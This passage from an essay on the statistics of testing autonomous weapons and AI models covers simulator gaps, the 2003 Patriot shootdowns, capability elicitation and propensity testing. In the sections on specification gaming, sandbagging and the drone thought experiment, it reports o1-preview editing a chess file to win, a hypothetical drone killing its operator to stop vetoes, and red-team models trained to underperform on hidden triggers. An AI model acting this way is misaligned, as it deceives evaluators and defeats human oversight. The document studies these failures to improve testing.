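while the expected share of runs whose type appeared only once is the same sum with *N* − 1 as the exponent. The two are almost equal. On average the estimate is too high by at most 1/*N*, which here is one in 100,000.

A reviewer might require testing to continue until the estimate falls below one in 100,000. At an estimate of 1.2 × 10<sup>−4</sup>, an army that fought 1,000 engagements would have about an 11% chance of seeing at least one new type of behavior. The estimate does not show how many types remain or how dangerous they are. The same estimate could reflect 12 unseen types that each occur once in 100,000 runs, or more than a million that each occur once in ten billion.

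Like the rule of three, the calculation assumes independent runs of unchanged software, drawn from the operational distribution. Testers must also be able to reliably distinguish new types of behavior from old ones. The estimate also needs a margin of error, because it is zero whenever no type has appeared exactly once, even if unseen types remain. The upper limit of Li and colleagues, described earlier, can provide one.

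Marcel Böhme's *STADS: Software Testing as Species Discovery* (2018) brought the idea to software testing by applying it to fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. A species can be, for example, a part of the program's code that an input reaches. If the tool has found no failures, the first failure would itself be a new species, so the next input is no more likely to cause a failure than to reveal a new species. Engineers can therefore estimate an upper limit on the remaining risk even when every test has passed.

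Directed search breaks the assumption that runs are independent and drawn from a fixed distribution. Many fuzzing tools use earlier results to choose the next inputs, much as adaptive stress testing does. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), Böhme and two colleagues found that the usual estimates substantially understate the risk for such tools, and that an engineer who relied on them might stop orders of magnitude too soon. A weapons program that uses directed search would therefore need to apply this stopping rule only to a separate set of random runs.

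## What the simulator and its checks leave out

The failure-rate limits calculated so far, and the Good–Turing estimate of how often new types of behavior will appear, are valid only if the simulator can produce the situations the battery will meet and the testers can recognize a failure when one occurs. If either condition is not met, more runs will not correct the problem.

### Situations the simulator never produces

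Let *e* be the share of real engagements that involve a situation missing from the simulator, and *q* the share of those in which the battery fails. If it fails in a share *r* of all other engagements, its real failure rate is

(1 − *e*)*r* + *eq*.

Clean runs are evidence that *r*, the failure rate in situations the simulator covers, is small, but they have no bearing on *e* × *q*, the rate of failures in situations it leaves out. The real failure rate is at least *e* × *q*, however many runs the battery passes. If one real engagement in 1,000 involves a missing situation (*e*), and the battery fails in a tenth of those (*q*), it will fail in at least one engagement in 10,000. After three million clean runs, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the failure rate at one in a million, which is 100 times too low.

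Testers rarely know *e* or *q*. If they know nothing about how the battery would cope with the missing situations, they must allow that it might always fail in them. In that case, the lowest upper limit on the failure rate that *n* clean runs can support is about 3/*n* + *e*. To claim a failure rate below one in a million, the testers would need evidence that fewer than one real engagement in a million falls outside the simulator.

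They could look for missing situations in live trials, but if *e* is 0.001, they would need about 3,000 randomly chosen engagements to have a 95% chance of meeting even one. If the battery fails in a tenth of the missing situations, they would need about 30,000 engagements to have the same chance of seeing a failure.

In February 2007, the computers on six F-22 fighters crashed as the aircraft crossed the international date line, taking down navigation, fuel systems and some communications. Some part of the code apparently could not handle the sudden change of date (Wood, 2023, *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*). The aircraft got home, and engineers soon fixed the fault. A simulator whose flights all stay on one side of the line could never reveal such a fault. The value of *e* also depends on the mission. It would be 0 for a squadron that trains only over Virginia and 1 for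 a squadron flying from Hawaii to Japan.

### What validation compares

Engineers validate a simulator by checking it against real-world measurements. Suppose the army flies 40 target drones past the real battery and records the weather, the flight paths, the radar echoes and what the software does. The engineers then simulate the same 40 flights and compare the results with the recordings, looking at how strong the echoes are, when the software starts each track, and how close the interceptors come to the drones. If the differences are within a tolerance chosen beforehand, they accept the simulator for those conditions.

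Engineers can most easily check a simulator against real tests in the conditions where they need simulation least. The army can easily fly a drone in light rain, but it cannot fire 30 missiles at an airfield with airliners nearby, and it may never obtain the enemy's newest jammer. In its autonomy guidebook, the Department of Defense warns that testers may lack good data for their models, and that large, representative samples are especially hard to get for combat against a foreign adversary. For those conditions, engineers have to extend a model that fits the easy cases or rely on intelligence estimates, and they have few real measurements that could reveal errors in either.

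A simulator can miss rare events even in conditions the army can measure. Suppose one radar echo in 10,000 from a certain helicopter looks like an echo from a missile. A set of 200 measured echoes has only a 2% chance of including one. Engineers could build a simulator that matches all 200 closely and never produces the dangerous echo.

Learned software may respond to details that the engineers did not think to compare. A simulated echo can match the real one in strength, duration and frequency and still lead the software to a different decision. Engineers can partly guard against this by running the software on both recorded and simulated echoes and comparing its decisions, but only for flights that took place.

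The department calls it a "reality gap" when a simulated environment fails to reflect real uncertainties and interactions. Narrowing this gap usually makes the simulator slower, but it can still be worthwhile. A fast simulator that completes three million clean runs but misses one real situation in 1,000 supports an upper limit on the failure rate of about one in 1,000. A slower one that completes only 30,000 clean runs but misses one situation in 10,000 supports a limit of one in 5,000. However, testers mostly have to guess the share of missing situations, even though they can count the runs exactly.

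### Opponents who look for untested conditions

The mix of situations a weapon will face in war is unknown in advance, and it changes in response to the weapon. If an air-defence battery copes well with fast, high-altitude attacks, the enemy has a reason to send slow, low ones. A driverless car's surroundings do not react like this; road works, for example, do not become more common because the car handles them badly.

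This can make *e* × *q* far too low an estimate of the failure rate. If the enemy learns to create the missing situations whenever it attacks, the failure rate in the earlier example rises from one in 10,000 to one in ten, with no change in the software. The enemy can do this without understanding why the battery fails, by noticing that one kind of attack keeps getting through and repeating it.

An enemy's options are limited. It cannot cause a cloudburst, although it can wait for one, and it may not be able to tell whether an attack succeeded because of a software fault or by luck. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) asks for confidence against adversaries who take "realistic and practicable countermeasures", which excludes fanciful ones. It also requires a new senior review if officials come to expect countermeasures substantially different from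 those they considered when they approved the weapon. That rule is sensible, but it depends on officials foreseeing the new countermeasure, or at least recognizing it early.

Even a simple reaction by the enemy can take a weapon outside its test conditions. Just Security describes a hypothetical drone swarm sent to attack a formation of tanks that scouts had seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. Testers who had simulated only intact formations would have no evidence of what the swarm would do next.

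A weapon's users also change the mix of situations it faces. The Department of Defense gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb built to hit stationary targets such as buildings. When crews needed to hit moving vehicles, they used their own judgment to work out new techniques. If commanders put an autonomous weapon to a new use, the department expects that testers will have to show whether the weapon can adapt, because it will not always have a human operator.

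### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot, an American air-defense system, shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of March 22. Patriot software had labeled it an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. Both crew members died. The second was a US Navy F/A-18, which the software had labeled a ballistic missile. Its pilot also died.

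The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry into the first incident. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path met the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the screen showed the battery's crew a missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. It got no reply, and the crew fired in self-defense, as their rules allowed.

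The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of Pentagon advisers, noted that coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights in an area with about 60 Patriot units, so the units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were two million such observations, two shootdowns would be a failure rate of one in a million, which a tester could easily have reported as excellent. The failure rate is much higher when measured per engagement. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft.

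Most of the evidence suggests that tests and training exercises had already revealed the problems behind the shootdowns. Hawley, who studied the incidents for the Army Research Laboratory, writes that a series of operational tests had shown the software misclassifying aircraft. His report is not an official Army position, but the Defense Science Board made a similar point about the encrypted identification system, whose poor performance had been seen in many training exercises.

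| What went wrong | Background | Kind of cause | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software confused aircraft with missiles | Operational tests had shown this, but upgrades did not fully fix it | Known and left unresolved | Hawley |
| Encrypted identification worked poorly | Many training exercises had shown this | Known and left unresolved | Defense Science Board |
| Crews did not correct the software's mistakes | The program assumed they could, but never tested it | Missed by testing | Hawley |
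| The Tornado's transponder had a fault its crew did not know about | It had passed a check on the ground before the flight | Missed by checks on the aircraft | Ministry of Defence |
| Criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad | They covered missiles from around the world, not just the threat from Iraq | Design | Ministry of Defence |
| Crews learned to fire early and trust the system | Training did not focus on spotting false alarms | Training | Ministry of Defence |
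| The battery lacked a set of identification codes and a direct link to headquarters | Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States | Procedure and supply | Ministry of Defence |
| Return routes did not allow for the Patriots' positions | A different route might have avoided the battery | Planning | Ministry of Defence |

The clearest gap in the testing, therefore, was that the Army relied on its crews to catch a known kind of software mistake without finding out whether they could. This was a poor assumption. For 12 years, the officers controlling Patriot fire had trained mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied", according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

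The British inquiry found that the battery crew in the Tornado incident had about a minute to decide, whereas Hawley gives less than ten seconds. The inquiry also concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, since the aircraft was changing its flight path. Waiting was a real option if they had a minute, but in less than ten seconds they could do little except accept or reject what the screen showed.

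None of the conditions behind the Tornado's loss was exotic. Testers could have simulated a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder descending toward a battery with poor communications and some codes missing. But a campaign that tested only the software, with complete equipment and all codes loaded, would have left out most of what went wrong.

The Army later tested revised Patriot software, and Hawley's team evaluated how the soldiers performed. Hawley reports that mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent" in that test. Although the test revealed this danger, the people running the program played it down, and their request to release the software mostly ignored the problems with operators and training.

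### Changes after testing

Although an update produces a different system, developers can sometimes carry most of the test evidence over to it. Suppose the battery has passed three million runs, and the developers then change how it handles more than 50 tracks and prove from the code that nothing has changed for 50 or fewer. If only one engagement in 1,000 exceeds 50 tracks, 3,000 clean runs with more than 50 tracks are enough to bound the added risk at about one failure in a million engagements.

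That saving depends on the proof. Retraining a neural network may alter every one of its weights, and engineers usually cannot show that any part of its behavior has stayed the same. They should rerun the old scenarios, but passing them shows only that the new version handles those cases.

The 2023 directive requires further tests for each new or revised operating state, and allows for a test of the whole system if a change affects how the weapon moves from one state to another. It also requires that engineers be able to reprogram the software quickly, which conflicts with the need for testing. An army that can reprogram its batteries overnight can correct a dangerous behavior or respond to a new enemy tactic, but it would then be relying on software that has had almost no testing.

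Some systems keep learning after they enter service. The Department of Defense says in its autonomy guidebook that test results for such a system are only a "snapshot". In its example, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, which could keep it off usable dirt roads. Continued learning can also erase earlier training, especially for important situations that the system seldom meets in use. For example, an air-defense battery that spent two years tracking airliners might get worse at recognizing missiles.

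If 1,000 batteries each learned from their own surroundings, the army would soon have 1,000 different systems, none of which would be the one that passed the tests. It could instead collect the data centrally, train one new version and test that version before sending it out. The batteries would then adapt more slowly, but the testers would know which software they were evaluating.

Evidence can also go out of date even if the software stays the same. A new type of friendly drone or a nearby wind farm could produce echoes that did not exist when the army built the simulator. The directive therefore requires reviewers to verify before fielding that someone will monitor changes in the environment, the incoming data and how soldiers use the weapon.

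### Failures that no check flags

Even if the simulator reproduced every real situation perfectly, a run would count as a failure only if the pass/fail check flagged it. Let *c* be the share of failures that the check catches, and *r* the true failure rate. The test log will then show failures at a rate of only *cr*. After *n* clean runs, the rule of three puts a limit of 3/*n* on *cr*, so the limit on *r* is

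3/(*cn*).

If the check catches every failure, three million clean runs support an upper limit of one in a million on the failure rate. If it catches one failure in 100, the limit rises to one in 10,000. If it catches none, as with the battery that wasted its interceptors on falling wreckage, the runs support no limit.

A complete check is hard to write because it requires a complete account of what the weapon should do. A multiplication circuit's output can be checked against a single correct number, but the right action for an air-defense battery may depend on how many interceptors to save for a second attack, and experienced officers could disagree about that. The Department of Defense admits that requirements for autonomous behavior are often incomplete, inconsistent, subjective or impossible to test.

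A system can also pass a check by taking the right action for the wrong reason. The department imagines a vehicle that seems to recognize stop signs but stops whenever it sees a certain shade of red. It will pass if the testers check only that it stops at every stop sign, and the fault will appear when it stops on a highway behind a red truck.

### Specification gaming

Specification gaming means meeting the stated objective in a way its designers did not want. It makes missing checks more dangerous because training a system to raise its score can push it toward behavior the score doesn't measure, whereas an ordinary bug falls outside the checks only by chance.

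In the late 1990s, the software engineer Robert Feldt used simulated evolution to design software for stopping aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable, and the software controls how hard the system brakes. Feldt's program generated many candidate controllers, scored each in a simulator, kept the best and varied them to produce the next generation. Controllers scored better if they put less force on the aircraft and its pilot.

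*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a 2018 paper by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues, describes a program that found nearly perfect controllers for landing a simulated aircraft suspiciously fast. Some of the controllers were applying a force so large that the number no longer fitted in the computer's memory. It rolled over to zero, and the simulator recorded a perfectly gentle landing. In a real landing, that force would have destroyed the aircraft and killed the pilot.

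A more recent case involved systems that could plan their own actions. For the 2025 paper *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, gave language models access to a computer and told them to win at chess against a very strong program. OpenAI's o1-preview sometimes edited the file that stored the position of the pieces to give itself a winning position, and the chess program resigned. A check of the result alone would have recorded a win.

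Feldt's controllers exploited an error in the simulator's arithmetic, and o1-preview exploited its ability to edit the game. Neither case involved a weapon, and neither shows how often an autonomous weapon would behave this way. They do show why developers should not train and test a system in the same simulator with the same scoring rule. If a system learns to exploit an error during training, the test will contain the same error and reward the system for exploiting it again.

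The Department of Defense recommends testing with independent, government-owned simulators. Such a simulator would probably have exposed Feldt's controllers, since a second team would be unlikely to make the same arithmetic mistake. Independence helps less if both teams write their checks from the same incomplete list of requirements.

### The drone that did not kill its operator

On June 1, 2023, the *Guardian* reported that an AI-controlled US Air Force drone had "killed" its operator in a simulation, and news outlets around the world picked up the story. The Air Force denied running any such simulation. The story came from remarks by Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, who said he had been describing a thought experiment. Wood quotes him as adding that "we've never run that experiment", though Hamilton considered the outcome plausible.

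In the thought experiment, the drone earned points for destroying enemy air defenses, but its operator could forbid an attack. The drone killed the operator to stop the vetoes. When its makers added a rule against killing the operator, it destroyed the control tower that the operator used to send the vetoes. The story is evidence of what one officer thought could happen, so it should not be listed among things that AI systems have done.

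Wood argues that even if the simulation had taken place, it would have been a success for testing, because tests are meant to find such behavior. He is also right to worry that public outrage over test failures encourages developers to hide them. But he assumes the testers would have noticed the behavior, even though the drone's score would have gone up. The simulator would also have needed to represent the operator and the tower as things the drone could destroy. If it had treated the veto as a signal with no source in the simulation, no number of runs would have produced the behavior.

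### Catching behavior that nobody listed

Testers can widen their checks by writing invariants, which are rules that should hold in every run regardless of the tactics. For the drone, an invariant might be that it never damages anything on its own side and that the operator's veto always works. This would protect both the operator and the tower, while a rule against killing the operator would miss the tower. For the battery, testers could limit how many interceptors it fires for each real missile in the scenario. The simulator has the true missile count even when the battery does not, so this rule would expose interceptors wasted on falling wreckage.

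Testers still have to think of the invariants. One way to find more is to list the losses that matter, such as a downed airliner, and work backward through every command that could cause one if given too early, too late or not at all. The Department of Defense describes a team that applied this method, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. After the aircraft had been through the mandatory safety processes, the team found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the flight-test procedures. The earlier processes had missed those issues, and nobody can say how many others the team missed.

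Broad rules also produce false alarms. During a massed attack, for example, the battery may have good reason to fire extra interceptors at one missile. A strict rule would flag many harmless runs for people to review, and loosening it would let some bad runs pass.

Anomaly detection needs less foresight. A program measures each run in many ways, such as shots fired, time spent tracking each object and changes of label, and picks out the runs that are far from the average. If it flags the strangest 0.1% of three million runs, people will have 3,000 to examine. The method can find behavior that nobody has described, as long as the behavior is unusual and affects something the program measures. It will probably miss a common fault, such as the battery firing at wreckage in a third of its runs, because the average already includes it.

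Unusual behavior can also be good. Wood discusses a proposed benchmark for autonomous weapons in which testers deliberately give a machine the wrong equipment for its task and let it explore new ways of fighting. An army that wants this kind of initiative cannot treat every surprise as a failure, so somebody has to decide which surprises are acceptable.

People who review a random sample of runs can make such judgments and are well placed to catch the common faults that anomaly detection misses. If a behavior appears in one run out of 100, a review of 300 runs has a 95% chance of including it and takes 50 hours at ten minutes a run. For a behavior that appears once in a million runs, reviewers would need to watch three million runs to have the same chance, which would take one person about 250 working years. They would also have to recognize the problem when they saw it, and the Patriot crews'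 trust in their screens suggests that people are not always good at questioning a machine that is usually right.

Testers can learn more from each run by recording what happens inside the system as well as what it does. The Department of Defense calls this cognitive instrumentation. The battery might log how it classified each object, its confidence in each classification, and the options it evaluated. Suppose it correctly holds its fire as a friendly helicopter flies past. The pass/fail check accepts the run, but a reviewer might see in the log that the software had lost track of the helicopter and never identified it as friendly, which is a dangerous weakness.

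The department describes this method as emerging. It warns that the method can produce more data than people can handle and may still not explain what an AI component is doing. A neural network's internal values have no obvious meaning in words, and a system's own explanation of a decision may not give the real cause. The logs also come from test runs, so they are a poorer guide to real use if the system can recognize tests and behaves differently in them.

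## The same limit in measuring what AI models can do

Developers and government testers face a similar problem when they test what a general-purpose AI model can do. Suppose they want to know whether a language model can break into a computer network without help. If it does so once without cheating, it has the ability. If it fails 100 times, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have worded the request badly, given it poor tools or allowed it too little computing time. The model may also have held back. A measured score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do.

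As with the battery, observing a behavior once proves more than any number of runs in which it doesn't appear. In both fields, careless testing also makes a system look safer than it is.

Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out a model's best performance, and the elicitation gap is the difference between that best performance and the score they measured. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a claim about a model's abilities that doesn't describe the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". It cites a finding by Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, that models often fail at a task when testers simply ask them to do it, but succeed with better elicitation.

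### Prompts and tools

Even a small change to the request can affect the score. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 language models on problems from a graduate economics exam. They answered 55.2% correctly when asked only for an answer and 62.2% when also asked to explain it. The models had explained 61% of their answers without being asked, so the request probably raised accuracy on the rest by more than the overall 7 percentage points.

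The software around a model can matter much more. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple video games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal themselves. Scores depend on how few actions a player needs compared with people. In July 2026, OpenAI looked into why its GPT-5.6 Sol model was doing badly and found two causes in the official harness, the program that shows the model the game and carries out its moves. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

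*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning and had old messages summarized instead of dropped. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but the organization that runs the benchmark has since also found large gaps.

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on an adapted one that let it carry its reasoning from one move to the next (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's analysis of an earlier model, explains why the organization reports both kinds of score. The standard setup makes comparisons fair by giving every company's model the same minimal interface. The adapted setup shows what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. A tester who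 wants to know the limits of GPT-6.2 Astra's ability should use the adapted score, because the standard setup alone would have led them to underestimate the model by about 30 points.

Gaps may be even larger for some other models. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the company's own harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. But the company was promoting a product and may not have used the same games, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

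### Computing time

Many models let the user choose how much reasoning they do before acting. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, at six levels of effort on both setups:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

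Going from low to maximum effort added 45 points on the standard setup but less than one on the adapted setup. More effort didn't always help. On the standard setup, the model did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little. Testers therefore can't measure the effect of each choice separately and add up the results.

This is the same problem of combinations that the battery's testers faced. If an evaluator has ten choices to make about prompts, tools, memory and effort, with five options for each, there are nearly 10 million setups. The cheapest run in the table cost about $17,000, so testing every setup at that price would cost about $170 billion.

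In practice, testers look for the best setup their time and money allow. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, calls for evaluating models at the upper limit of their abilities, and mentions methods ranging from carefully written prompts to external tools. Reading the logs also helps, because if a model fails by repeatedly mistyping one command, testers can fix that and try again. If it never forms a sensible plan, the failure is stronger evidence that it lacks the ability, though a better prompt might still help.

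### Further training

Testers with access to a model's weights can also change the model itself. In an example from Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026), GPT-6 Astra changed about one in every 6,000 weights of the small open model Qwen3.5-0.8B. Qwen's score on 500 competition math problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Before the edit, it had repeated itself until it reached the length limit on 93% of the problems.

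The edit probably uncovered an ability the model already had. The unedited model scored between 44% and 52% with its long reasoning mode off, which is the default. A tester who ran it only with that mode on would have badly underestimated it, and could have corrected the mistake by changing one setting. Similar edits to Google's Gemma 3 270M raised its score from 6.8% to 7.7% at most, so the gap in one model is a poor guide to the gap in another.

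The more common method is fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a small set of examples. It can bring out an ability that prompts don't, but it can also teach the model a new one. The difference matters less to a tester worried about misuse, because someone with the model's weights could do the same training.

### Experiments with hidden abilities

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To study whether testers would notice, researchers train a model to perform poorly unless a password appears in its input. They use the password to measure the model's full ability, then see how much of it testers can recover without the password. *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 paper, used this design to compare methods of drawing out hidden abilities. Fine-tuning worked best, and giving the model a few worked examples in the prompt was moderately effective.

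*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) turned the design into a contest. A red team built five models, two of which hid an ability. A blue team had to work out which two, without knowing how the red team had trained them. In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In the second, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models on up to 16 correct demonstrations of a task.

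The red team trained one of the two sandbagging models, Cedar, to imitate the answers of a much smaller model, so its mistakes looked like a weak model's genuine mistakes. The other, Oak, did badly only on hacking puzzles, and only when its tool description was indented with the usual four spaces. With two spaces, it performed normally. The red team also gave some models odd habits to mislead the blue team. The last two columns show how likely the blue team thought each model was to be sandbagging.

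| Model | What the red team had built | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | sandbagged on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | harmless, with too many double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | harmless, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | harmless small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified only one model correctly in the first phase. It suspected all three harmless models and wrote that it was "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". In the second phase it classified two correctly. Training Cedar on a single correct answer restored its full performance, which exposed it. The team ran out of time to try the same method on Oak with a hacking puzzle, but later analysis showed that this would probably have worked.

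The demonstration had to come from the task on which the model was sandbagging. Training on other tasks did not restore the hidden ability, and neither did training the models not to refuse requests. This limits how far testers can rely on the method, because they can easily write a correct answer to a multiple-choice question but may not have a correct demonstration of a dangerous task that no person has yet done.

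Training also improved some of the harmless models, so a higher score afterward did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. An evaluator who only wants to know the most a model can do doesn't need to determine whether it was sandbagging.

In these experiments, the red team could use the password to prove that the model had the ability, so a failed recovery shows that the method missed it. An ordinary evaluation has no password, so if prompting and training bring out nothing, the testers can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or they have failed to find it.

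The experiments resemble planting known errors in a program to estimate how many the tests would catch, and they share its weakness. Taylor and colleagues warn that an ability hidden behind a password may be easier to recover than one that a model conceals for reasons of its own. The experiments also used very few models. Two recoveries out of two would happen one time in four even if the method worked only half the time, and at the usual 95% level they rule out only success rates below about 22%. The hidden abilities were measured on tests with clear right answers, and both sandbagging models came from the same original model.

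### Arguing that a model cannot do something dangerous

AI developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs. If a model seems unable to help with a serious attack, the developer can argue that it is safe to release without the strictest protections. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) calls this an inability safety case. For hacking, the argument might run as follows:

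1. Anyone using the model to attack a power grid would need it to complete certain tasks.
2. Testers made a serious effort to elicit those abilities, and the model's best score stayed below a danger threshold.
3. Nobody who gets access to the model will elicit enough additional ability to cross that threshold.
4. The model therefore cannot make such an attack possible.

The third step is a prediction, and the test results alone cannot establish it. Suppose the threshold is 20% and the model's best score is 8%. If someone later triples that score, as OpenAI's two settings did on ARC-AGI-3, it will reach 24% and pass the threshold.

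How far the prediction can be trusted depends on who can use the model and what they can change. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, it can limit fine-tuning, watch for misuse, and withdraw the model if someone finds a better way to elicit a dangerous ability. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can train the model further and combine it with tools that do not exist yet. The prediction would then have to hold for as long as people keep copies. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have sometimes brought out hidden abilities long after a model's release.

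The argument also assumes that the model did not hold back and that the testers' training methods were good enough. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* discusses some ordinary ways fine-tuning could fall short. A model may do a task best by a method that no person would use, so training it to imitate human demonstrations could make it perform worse. The model may also need more examples than the testers have.

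A developer can make the narrower claim that a model can't do something dangerous without writing out its reasoning, which people could then monitor. *A Concrete Roadmap* considers this claim. A score can still be too low if the model sandbags, and it can also be too high because the model may use its final answer to reason.

The forum comment *Why are you sure that effective "evals" can exist even in principle?* questions whether any set of tests could show that a system lacks a capability, however it is elicited. Finite testing alone probably can't show this, but developers do not always need such a strong claim. They can argue that people with a certain budget and kind of access are unlikely to elicit capabilities above the threshold in the next six months, and then test again. Strong evidence for that would include scores far below the threshold, little improvement from several different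 elicitation methods, and failures on much easier versions of the task.

### How far the parallel with weapons goes

The parallel is closest when people use a system in ways nobody tested. ARC-AGI-3 players with better memory did far better than the standard tests had suggested, and two spaces of indentation changed how Oak behaved. A weapons program could have the same problem if the army connects its battery to a new radar network or changes the format of the data the battery receives. The decision software would be the same, but the old tests would not show how it behaves with the new inputs.

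The parallel is weaker in what the tests are meant to measure. A capability test is meant to find the most a model can do, so one genuine success among many attempts can be enough. A reviewer deciding whether to field a weapon also needs to know how often it fails. Correctly identifying a friendly helicopter once shows that the battery can do it, but the battery might still misidentify the next one.

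*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested whether AI models that can answer a question do so consistently. It gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, in groups of four similar versions. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but the average fell to 85.8% when models had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and the different versions. Some weaker models did much worse. One scored 18.6% on consistency, even though every model in the main comparison scored at least 98.5% when one success in four was enough.

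Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent model, at 92.4%. It scored 100% on the adapted version of ARC-AGI-3 but could not answer easy questions correctly every time.

These percentages do not measure how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers built each group around a question that at least one of five earlier models had gotten wrong at least once in four tries. Like a directed search, this method concentrates on weak spots, and the researchers had no operational distribution to correct for it. Even a high score on single tries would not be reassuring, because a system that is right 97% of the time has only about a 5% chance of making 100 independent decisions without an error.

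Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. That is a concern for weapons that identify targets from images, although the exam tested general-purpose models that were not built for that task.

The maximum still matters in weapons testing when an enemy can choose the conditions. An enemy needs only one tactic that reliably makes the battery fail, just as someone misusing a model needs only one setup that works, so testers should search hard for both.

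## The same limit in testing AI models for dangerous tendencies

A model that can break into a computer network may do so only when asked, or it may do so whenever a task gets difficult. Propensity is how readily a system does something it is able to do, in given conditions. Testers try to measure it with propensity evaluations, checking for tendencies such as deceiving users, helping people make weapons, and taking unauthorized actions.

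Testers can show that a model is able to do something by getting it to succeed once. One bad act also shows that a tendency exists, but a developer deciding whether to release the model needs to know how often it will act that way across millions of requests that no tester has seen. To estimate that rate, testers need requests that resemble real use, a way to detect the behavior, and a model that behaves the same way in tests as it would outside them.

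Trying harder to elicit dangerous behavior makes a capability test more accurate but can make a propensity test misleading. If testers rewrite their prompts or retrain the model until it does something dangerous, they learn that it can do so, but not how often it would with ordinary users.

### Harmful answers that appear once in thousands of tries

A language model normally chooses each word partly at random, so it may refuse a request a thousand times and then comply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put each of 313 harmful requests from a safety benchmark to five open models 10,000 times. One was for help writing an email that would trick people into revealing their banking details. None of the requests used a jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's safety training. Another model judged whether each answer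 was harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer on a single try | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For the single try, the model always picked the most likely next word. Some requests produced a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more samples. A small test could also have made the less safe model look safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B until each request had about 1,000 samples, and to more requests after that.

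With so many samples, even rare mistakes by the judge matter. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would get at least one false alarm. The Olmo result suggests that the actual rate was lower, since a false-alarm rate above about one in 50,000 would by itself have pushed Olmo's figure above 17.9%. Unless the judge was much less accurate on the other models' answers, its errors cannot explain most of the harmful answers from the Llama and Qwen models.

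### Forecasting from the most dangerous requests

Ten thousand samples for each request is too expensive for routine testing, and testers will still have tried only a tiny share of the requests that users will send. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict what a larger set of requests would bring out. They give each request an elicitation probability, which is the chance that a single answer to it will show the behavior. If the requests have elicitation probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and so on up to *p<sub>n</sub>*, the chance of seeing the behavior at least once is

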